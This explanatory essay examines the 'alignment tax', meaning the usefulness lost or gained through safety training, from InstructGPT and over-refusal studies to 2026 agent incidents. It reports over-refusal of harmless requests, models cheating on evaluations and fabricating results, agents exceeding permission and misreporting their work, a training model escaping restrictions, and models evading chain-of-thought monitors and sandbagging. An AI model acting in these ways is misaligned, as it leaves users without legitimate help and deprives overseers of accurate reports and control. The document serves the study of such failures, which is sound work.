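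One would expect both results from a model that is better at following instructions of any kind. Contractors' strong preference for InstructGPT is therefore evidence that teaching a model to follow instructions is worthwhile. Measuring how much usefulness a model loses by refusing requests requires comparing it with a model trained only to be helpful.

### Anthropic's two kinds of assistant

Anthropic could make that comparison in 2022 because it collected feedback on helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model to help with tasks such as writing or planning, and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse one.

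Reward models trained on only one set of feedback did much worse than chance on the other, picking the preferred reply well under half the time. They had learned something close to the opposite of the preferences in the other set. This makes sense, because the most helpful answer to a request for a robbery plan is also the most harmful one.

A reward model trained on both sets of data could learn to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, and large models did so more easily. When Anthropic increased the weight on harmlessness tenfold, a reward model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost only 1.5%. Bai and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, so they have less need to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

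Anthropic then trained some assistants for helpfulness alone and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful answers from the helpful-only assistants. The researchers described the assistants trained for both goals as "both very helpful and much less harmful", but they could still measure a tension between the two goals in them. Whether the tax from harmlessness training was negative or positive thus depended on the baseline. Anthropic's large assistants trained for both goals were more accurate than the base model on standard benchmarks, but they were somewhat less helpful, and much less harmful, than a helpful-only assistant.

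The benchmark gains also understate how much refusals can reduce an assistant's usefulness. They came from questions about knowledge, common sense and trivia, such as which ending best completes a story, which an assistant has little reason to refuse. A model that refused every nurse's question about drug overdoses could still score just as well on these tests.

Anthropic's earlier assistants show how much helpfulness a model can lose when training strikes the wrong balance with harmlessness. Many of them gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that a model can score well on harmful prompts by recognising them and saying that it can't answer, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Their data collection made this worse because crowdworkers picked the more harmful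 reply, so the model learned what to avoid but saw no examples of a very good response to a harmful request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

### Refusal training and reasoning

Later researchers measured the same kind of loss in reasoning models like OpenAI's o1. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model that its developers built by training an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues then trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, making five passes through the set.

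They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they made themselves, every response is a short, fixed passage of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the responses first reason about the request at length. They measured ability by average accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They measured harm by asking each model 1,000 harmful questions and having a moderation model judge the answers. The last two columns of the table show the tax relative to each of the two possible baselines.

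| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) | Tax against Qwen | Tax against s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.76 | 16.7 | | |
| s1.1, before safety training | 63.40 | 60.4 | −22.64 | |
| s1.1 after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.8 | −15.55 | 7.09 |
| s1.1 after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.8 | 8.27 | 30.91 |

Reasoning training produced all of the SafeChain model's accuracy gain over Qwen, and safety training then removed about a third of what reasoning training had added. The SafeChain model is still much more accurate than Qwen, so a developer who reported only that comparison could claim a large negative tax. But it also gives harmful answers almost twice as often as Qwen. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than Qwen.

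Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen assistant, and tested them on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and reduced harmful answers to 6.3% for one and 1.2% for the other. The results for SafeChain were less consistent. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The SafeChain paper had reported that training on SafeChain could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs.

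These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would accept. The safety training included no ordinary tasks to maintain the model's other skills, and DirectRefusal trained it on 1,000 examples in which the reasoning stopped almost at once. The average also gives the 30 problems in AIME as much weight as 500 mathematics problems, so three more wrong answers on AIME lower the AIME score by ten points. The measure of harm is also flawed, since one of the published harmful questions asks what the "f word" is in Spanish, which many people would be happy for a model to answer. Some of the measured gain in safety may therefore be over-refusal, which the experiment did not test.

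The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors, so the development tax was close to zero and almost all of the alignment tax was lost performance.

### Methods that claim to remove the loss

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* attributes part of the loss to interference between what a model learns at different stages. Each step of safety training changes the parameters in the direction that best improves the safety objective, and that direction may undo something that earlier training put in place. The remedy starts with a small sample of general tasks, about 200 examples each for helpfulness and truthfulness. From these, the researchers calculate the directions in which a change would most affect the model's general abilities. They then remove from each safety step the part that lies along those directions:

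$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j \rangle\, u_j$$

Here *g* is the step that safety training would take, and the *u* terms are perpendicular unit vectors that together cover the general tasks. The remaining step, *g̃*, leaves performance on the sampled tasks roughly unchanged if it is small. The method aims for a tax of zero, and it protects only abilities that resemble those in the sample.

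The researchers tested it on two openly available assistants that had already learned to follow instructions, so the baseline is close to the helpful-only model needed to answer the question. Safety training used 10,000 examples. The models first imitated safe answers, then learned from comparisons between better and worse ones. In the table, StrongREJECT is the safety test. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SimpleQA tests short factual answers, MMLU tests broad knowledge, and AdvGLUE tests understanding of text altered to mislead the model.

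| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | After ordinary safety training | With the method | Llama3.1-8B before | After ordinary safety training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| AdvGLUE | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |

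Ordinary safety training hurt instruction-following most, and that was the skill behind RLHF's gains. The method recovered nearly all of that loss on Qwen and a little over half of it on Llama, but Qwen's MMLU score fell further with the method than without it.

The paper's summary figure could give a different impression, because it reports an average gain of 42.7% for Qwen with the method, against 34.0% for ordinary safety training. Each figure is the mean of ten percentage changes, four on safety tests and six on general ones. Five of the six general scores fell even with the method, and one safety test, on which Qwen's score rose from 16.0 to 63.6, contributes about 30 of the 42.7 points. The paper advises readers to consult the individual results. These show large gains in safety with a small remaining loss in general performance, which is a good result but not a negative tax.

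The method also makes training slower. The first stage took 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 2 hours 56 minutes with it. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, a more common remedy similar to OpenAI's use of pretraining text, took 4 hours 5 minutes.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims to have effectively eliminated the tax for reasoning models. The paper defines the tax as any fall in reasoning performance and counts a rise as zero, so the tax can never be negative. The training rewards a model for considering in its reasoning whether a request is safe, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice when it refuses. The model trains on mathematics, programming and general questions at the same time.

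The training also adjusts steps that would hurt reasoning:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

Here *g_s* is the safety step and *g_r* is the step that would best improve reasoning. If the two point in compatible directions, the minimum is zero and the safety step is unchanged. If they conflict, the formula removes the part of the safety step that works against reasoning. A safety step that also helps reasoning can therefore keep that benefit, whereas the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* would remove both the benefit and the harm to reasoning.

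Sun and colleagues averaged scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The average rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, they reported only the MMLU score, which fell from 86.6 to 85.3. These changes are small, and safety improved a great deal in the three smaller models. For example, the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8.

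The small gains in reasoning are weak evidence for a negative tax because the models were also trained on mathematics and programming. Without this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93.1 to 90.6 on MATH500 and from 33.7 to 30.1 on a programming test. Leaving out the adjustment to the safety steps lowered the mathematics score by the same amount and the programming score by less. A fair test of whether safety training helps reasoning would compare the model with one that had the same mathematics and programming training but no safety training.

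### Refusing harmless requests

A reasoning benchmark can't show whether a model has started to refuse requests it should answer. Researchers test for this over-refusal with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Sun and colleagues ran three such tests on their 7-billion-parameter model and on others that started from the same point but had different safety training. The safety score is the average of two tests that use harmful prompts.

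| Safety training | Safety score | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 | 4.7 |
| SafeChain | 59.3 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 94.3 | 35.0 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1 | 64.7 |
| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 99.0 | 47.7 |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 96.1 | 22.3 |

Every method that scored high on safety also made the model refuse far more harmless prompts. SAVeR² does best on the two measures together, but only after training on harmless prompts that look dangerous, and it still refuses them almost five times as often as the original model.

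The low tax on reasoning and the lower rate of refusals may also belong to different models. In the main results, the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model has the same scores on both safety tests as the version trained without harmless examples. The reasoning average of 64.8 therefore probably comes from that version, which refused 47.7% of harmless prompts. A developer who used it would see almost no loss in mathematics, but the model would often refuse harmless requests from customers whose work sounds dangerous.

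Outright refusals are only part of the alignment tax. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four openly available models with versions edited to remove their tendency to refuse. In many models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal activity, and editing the parameters can stop the model from using it. The edited model serves as an approximate helpful-only baseline, which outsiders otherwise rarely have. The technique requires access to a model's parameters, so the study could not apply it to the closed models that most people use.

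They translated 100 prompts from each of three over-refusal tests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 prompts including the English originals. For each prompt, GPT-5-mini judged whether the original or the edited model gave the more helpful answer. The safety cost is the percentage of comparisons that the edited model won. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese checked about 100 judgements each, and they agreed with GPT-5-mini 88 to 93% of the time when neither called a tie.

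Safety training worsened answers to harmless requests more in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of them it also gave less protection. In Chinese, training had improved safety about as much as in English, but the loss in quality was still larger in most of the models. Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern. Its edited version won 57.4% of comparisons in English, 55.6% in Chinese and between 44% and 47% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower figures to Qwen3's weaker safety training in those languages, which had less effect on responses to both harmful and harmless requests.

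On the hardest of the three tests, refusals explained most of the edited model's advantage. On the other two, the original and edited models refused about equally often, yet the judge still preferred the edited model's answers. When both models answered, the edited one usually won because its answer was more practical or more complete. Counting refusals would miss this difference, and a user who gets the weaker answer can't tell that a better one was available.

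Editing a model might also damage it in ways unrelated to safety, so Yoon and colleagues trained a pair of models. They gave two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model the same 60,000 examples of ordinary instructions in several languages. They then trained one copy on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The copy without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages, close to the pattern for the edited Qwen3-32B. This test is stricter than most because it compares safety training with the same amount of other training. In English, on prompts that sound dangerous, the ordinary examples produced the more helpful model. The result does not extend to everyday requests, which rarely trigger refusals.

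One way to reduce these costs is to train models to give safe partial answers. Bai and colleagues suggested this in 2022, writing that a better response to a harmful request would explain why it was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it, as a "hostage negotiator" would. OpenAI adopted a related approach, called safe completions, for GPT-5 in 2025. It had trained earlier models to either answer or refuse each request. GPT-5 instead learns to be as helpful as it can within limits on what its answer may contain. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical reaction might get the general principle without the quantities and temperatures.

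OpenAI reported that this training made models both safer and more helpful than refusal training did, especially on dual-use questions. That is a negative tax if the baseline is a model trained to refuse. A helpful-only model would still give a fuller answer than the partial one, so the gain comes from reducing the helpfulness lost to an existing safety measure.

### Is usefulness being counted as safety?

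If the gain from RLHF came mostly from following instructions, a critic can object that it was not a gain from safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) provides empirical evidence for this objection.

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve general tests, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They combined these into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured how the models differed, which accounted for 71% of the variation. For each safety test, they calculated how closely the ranking of models by safety matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, results on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treat anything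 below 40% as low.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as another model judges it | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | −31.4% |
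| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined rose with capability, so a company could improve those scores by training a larger model. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most here, because they measure the kind of preference that OpenAI's contractors expressed for InstructGPT. If alignment means winning such comparisons, it is unsurprising that alignment makes models more capable, since people prefer capable models. Ren and colleagues also describe the criticism that this is "business alignment", which reduces human values to preferences about summaries and code.

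More capable models, however, did worse on measures of dangerous knowledge, because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2025 among their reasoning models. The original Qwen assistant and the three models built from it ranked in the same order by GPQA accuracy and by how often they gave harmful answers. At the top, s1.1 scored 58.6% on GPQA and gave harmful answers 60.4% of the time, while Qwen, at the bottom, scored 40.4% and gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time. On these measures, a safety gain has to come from something that counteracts this trend.

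The usual reply is that following a person's intentions is part of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment that way, and argued that a model trained to predict web text has the wrong objective. Ren and colleagues describe a version of this argument that separates capability, meaning what a model can do, from "aimability", meaning how easily people can direct it towards particular goals. They are sceptical of this argument, and conclude that many such distinctions make no practical difference on the tests researchers use.

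InstructGPT gives the reply more support than those correlations suggest. Ren and colleagues compared different models, most of which differed in size and training data, so their results can't show what happens when a developer tunes a single model. OpenAI compared models of the same size. People's preference for the model rose sharply after tuning, while its scores on several capability tests stayed level or fell, which would be strange if preference only measured capability. InstructGPT could also follow instructions to summarise code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although its feedback data contained very few examples of either. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but only with more careful prompting, so human feedback had made the model easier to direct.

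Ren and colleagues accept that researchers could avoid the problem by holding the model fixed when comparing safety methods, but they think such conventions break down. Once a test becomes popular, companies have a strong incentive to raise their scores by any means, including using a larger model. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report its correlation with capability.

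Even if aimability is real, it protects against only some harms. A model that does what people intend is less likely to misread an instruction or invent a fact in a summary, and those failures can be serious in a hospital or a bank. But it also gives better help to people with bad intentions, as InstructGPT did when the prompt asked for bias. The evidence for a negative tax from RLHF concerns models that fail their users. Refusal training addresses users who misuse models, and its measured tax ranges from almost nothing to half of a model's reasoning score. The best recent methods bring that tax close to zero on general tests, but it remains for people whose harmless questions sound dangerous.

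## Do newer measures that make models easier to control pay for themselves?

The chatbots of 2022 answered one message at a time, and users could usually judge the answers. By 2026 companies were selling agents, systems that work on a task for hours, running programs, reading documents and operating other software, while the user sees little except the result. Control should be worth most for agents, since a customer who can't follow the work has to rely on the agent to do what they asked and to report accurately on how it went.

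Two faults reduce that value most. The first is reward hacking, where a model scores well by exploiting the grading method instead of doing the task. The second is exceeding authorised scope, where an agent takes steps that nobody has allowed, such as using an outside service that its instructions rule out.

### Work that only looks finished

Reward hacking is expensive because it makes failure look like success. Suppose a company gives an agent 100 jobs, each worth $1,000, at a cost of $50 per attempt, and the agent does 60 of them properly. If the agent reports the other 40 as failures, the company gains 60 × $1,000 − 100 × $50 = $55,000. If the agent fakes the other 40 instead, the company can check every job at $200 each, which cuts its gain to $35,000. If it skips the checks and uses the 40 faulty results, and each costs $2,000 to fix, it loses $25,000. In this example, the company would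 pay up to an extra $200 a job for an agent that reliably admits failure, because it could then stop checking.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, met the same problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it put code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests that would grade it. Its estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how the cheating is scored.

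| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and judged from other benchmarks that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. It also believes that the prompts in the testing software and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. But the gap between 11 hours and 270 resembles the gap between what customers get and what they think they are getting, if their only check is a test that the agent can fool. The problem extends beyond coding tests. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as R&D World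 reported. A customer who commissions research from such a model may learn that the results were fabricated only after acting on them.

### Persistence and permission

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and marketed it partly as easier to control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says customers can delegate tasks "with greater confidence". To support this, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra was also faster and more capable in a simulated test of office work on a computer, scoring 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against Sol's 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

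OpenAI changed a great deal between the two models, so although the gains in both capability and control look like a negative tax, comparing the models can't show that better control raised performance, or even that it didn't lower it. A second group of testers, the UK's AI Security Institute, also got a different result on control. It found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported.

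OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less prone to "laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but more likely to continue without asking permission, use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and describe its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

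The trade-off arises because an agent encounters a lack of permission much like any other obstacle. A missing file, a failing program and a blocked website all keep it from finishing a task, and training that rewards finishing teaches it to get past them. Customers want the agent to work around the missing file but stop at the blocked website. A measure that made it stop more readily at every obstacle would carry a positive alignment tax, because it would leave more tasks unfinished. Teaching the agent to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart would avoid that tax, but Jain described the balance between persisting and stopping as difficult to find.

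OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It had planned a release in October, so the delay was between two and a half and seven weeks. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra during the delay, so it lost only the difference between what the old model earned and what the new one would have earned. On a benchmark of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that improvement GPT-6.1 Astra already had.

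It is less clear that the delay improved control. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI presumably judged the remaining fault to be milder, since it released the model. The episode is good evidence that a company will give up some weeks of sales over such faults, but weaker evidence that the delay was enough to fix them.

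### The September pause

Failures of control can also cost a developer money before any customer is involved. In September 2026 a research model that OpenAI was training got around a restriction and gained limited internet access. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

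OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after tightening security and cutting off the models' internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incident happened on 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found flaws the company had not known about. They also found a flaw in a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. The tool's maintainers have since fixed the flaw in a new release, which benefits everyone who uses the tool.

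Estimates of the alignment tax usually leave out interruptions like this one. If better control during training prevents a pause, the developer gets its next model sooner, which is a negative time-to-deployment tax. An eleven-day pause is short compared with the months a release takes, but agents that exceeded their scope have caused OpenAI other problems. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each case takes staff time to investigate and may make a potential customer trust OpenAI less.

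### Training against reward hacking

Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. If a model passes the tests without solving the problem, training rewards the exploit and makes the model more likely to look for another. The developer can repair the grader so that the exploit no longer earns a reward. This takes engineering time, but it removes nothing useful from the model, and the developer stops using compute to reinforce the exploit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists changes to its grading during reinforcement learning among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's better alignment, but it doesn't quantify their effect. Even so, repairing graders is the measure most likely to pay for itself, because a faulty grader also harms capability training.

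No developer can find every exploit, so another approach is to detect cheating and withhold the reward. Suppose the model solves a task honestly with probability *p*, cheating always passes the tests, and the developer catches a fraction *d* of cheating. A success earns 1, and cheating that the developer catches earns a penalty of *c*. Cheating then brings the model less on average than honest work only if

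$$(1-d) - c\,d < p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d > \frac{1-p}{1+c}$$

If the model solves a task honestly 20% of the time and there is no penalty for cheating, the developer has to catch more than 80% of cheating. Near the limit of the model's ability, where *p* is close to zero, the developer has to catch nearly all of it. A penalty as large as the reward lowers the first threshold to 40%. But it also widens the gap in reward between caught and missed cheating from 1 to 1 + *c*, so the model gains more from hiding what it does.

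A customer can't easily tell a model that has stopped cheating from one that hides its cheating better, and METR worries that the developer may not be able to either. METR called Sol's open misbehaviour reassuring, because methods that caught the cheating would probably also have caught something worse. It wrote that it could become more concerned if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR gave some grounds for this concern, since they included Sol's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

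Inoculation prompting is a cheaper measure that tries to limit the damage from cheating that slips through. Models that learn a narrow bad habit in training sometimes become worse behaved in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. With inoculation prompting, the developer gives the model explicit context for the bad behaviour during training, which makes the model less likely to carry it over into other situations. *Alignment Pretraining* names it as one of the best current defences against emergent misalignment. It requires little more than rewording prompts, but it does not stop the cheating itself, so customers still bear that cost.

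### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

Developers protect agents against prompt injection by training them to rank instructions by their source. The developer's rules come first and the user's request second, while text the agent finds in a document counts only as information. Without this ranking, a stranger could take over a company's agent by sending it a message, and few companies would give such an agent access to their files.

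Training an agent to distrust instructions in documents hurts performance mainly when those instructions are legitimate. For example, an agent asked to follow the steps in a manual might hesitate or ask first. Developers can reduce this problem by teaching the agent that when a user asks it to follow a manual, the manual's instructions carry the user's authority. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol and takes fewer destructive or unauthorised actions, such as losing data or making unapproved transactions, in tests that imitate a browser and an office computer. This comparison has the same weakness as the one on scope, but the commercial case doesn't depend on it, because customers will pay for an agent that strangers can't redirect even if it is slightly slower.

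### Adding text about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tests a measure applied much earlier, during pretraining. A base model learns how AI systems behave from what people write about them, and much of that is fiction or warnings about AI that deceives people or seeks power. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training text, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They asked each model thousands of questions that offered two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with goals of its own.

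The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one with added documents 9%. The researchers had written the documents about the same scenarios as the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which they wrote none. Removing text about AI from the training data worked less well and left the rate at 31% on the main set. The difference between the ordinary model and the one with added documents remained after the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the other 9%.

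Adding the documents throughout training meant generating them and processing about 1% more text. The researchers also tried adding them only in a final stage of a billion words or word fragments, about 0.2% of the original training text. Half of the text in that stage came from the synthetic documents. This gave most of the benefit. The finished assistants made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time with the short final stage and 13.2% with documents throughout.

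The table shows what happened to the assistants' abilities, in percentages. It covers MMLU (broad knowledge), IFEval (following instructions), ARC Easy (school science), GSM8K (simple mathematics) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects). The average also includes two other tests.

| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| ARC Easy | 85 | 74 | 83 |
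| GSM8K | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| PIQA | 66 | 55 | 63 |
| IFEval | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Average of seven tests | 49 | 45 | 47 |

The researchers call this a minimal safety tax, which is fair for the average but less so for some tests. They describe MMLU as largely unaffected, but the cheaper version lost 6 points on it. They trained each model only once, so some differences may be due to chance. The measured tax is small and positive. The models did not get better at following instructions, which was the improvement that offset the tax from RLHF.

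The benefit is also hard to sell. The questions concern power-seeking, deception and avoiding shutdown, which few customers have encountered. The tests had small models choose between two written options, which is very different from the work agents do. The added documents also did not protect the models against emergent misalignment. A developer would adopt this measure as cheap insurance, and would see a return only if something went wrong without it.

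### Using AI to do the alignment work

Automation could reduce the development tax. For InstructGPT, this tax was largely human work, and agents can now write code and run experiments. If an agent runs an experiment that would take a researcher 100 hours, and a person needs 30 hours to check it, human time falls by 70%. The agent saves no human time if the checker has to repeat the experiment to believe the result. Checkers are more likely to have to do this when a model fabricates research results, so the savings depend on first fixing the faults that the research is meant to study.

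The same agents also speed up capabilities research. According to the safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If agents halve the cost of both alignment work and everything else, the tax stays the same percentage of the total. It falls only if automation helps alignment research more than other work, and there is some reason to expect the opposite. Agents do best when a program can score the result, as with a coding benchmark, and it is much harder to score whether a model would behave well unobserved.

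### The monitorability tax

Training can't remove every fault, so developers also watch what their models do, for example by having a second model read the chain of thought. Monitorability is how well such an overseer can tell what the model is doing. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the company measured it with 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some altered the task in a controlled way and asked whether a monitor could tell why the model's behaviour had changed. Others asked whether it could predict that a model had cheated on a coding task. The score is

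$$\text{score} = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, however much cheating it catches.

Reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A large model that reasons briefly does more of its thinking in internal computation that nobody can read. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining differed by a factor of about 100 and compared them at equal scores on tests of mathematics, science and coding. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor,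 but it needed more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax, and uses the same term for the slight loss of capability when the smaller model doesn't quite catch up. Leike's conversion lets both be expressed in the same units. If the smaller model needs a quarter as much computing for each word but writes six times as many words, the tax is 6 ÷ 4 − 1 = 50%.

OpenAI warned that it had trained each model only once, on tasks much like those in the tests, and had not counted the extra time users would wait. It also found a cheaper option for doubtful cases, which was to ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This gave the monitor more reasoning to read, and a developer can do it afterwards, only for the cases it wants to examine.

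In December 2025 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not seem to make models much harder to monitor. It based this on two training runs and said larger ones might be different. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind the report, also found that its tests could detect simple models deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. Nine months later OpenAI announced that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Compared with Sol, Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid encoded reasoning in ordinary text. It stressed that most of the findings came from tests that pushed the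 model to evade monitoring, but said it took the trend seriously. According to the report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

This fall in monitorability makes the evidence of better control harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding-agent tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90, then 45 flags for Astra could mean 50 misdeeds with the same detection rate, or 100 misdeeds with half the detection rate. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a sceptical commentary on LessWrong, suggests that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. Lower monitorability is a less likely explanation for Astra's result on the test of whether it went beyond its target, because that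 test probably relies more on its actions than on its reasoning. But Mowshowitz argues that Astra often recognises when someone is testing it, and a model that knows this may behave better than it would in real use.

### Watching and waiting

Monitoring has a running cost even when it works. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and says this comes at "significant compute cost". Pachocki also described OpenAI's policy of not supervising the reasoning itself, which rules out an easy way to reduce the number of alarming passages. METR counts this policy among OpenAI's good practices.

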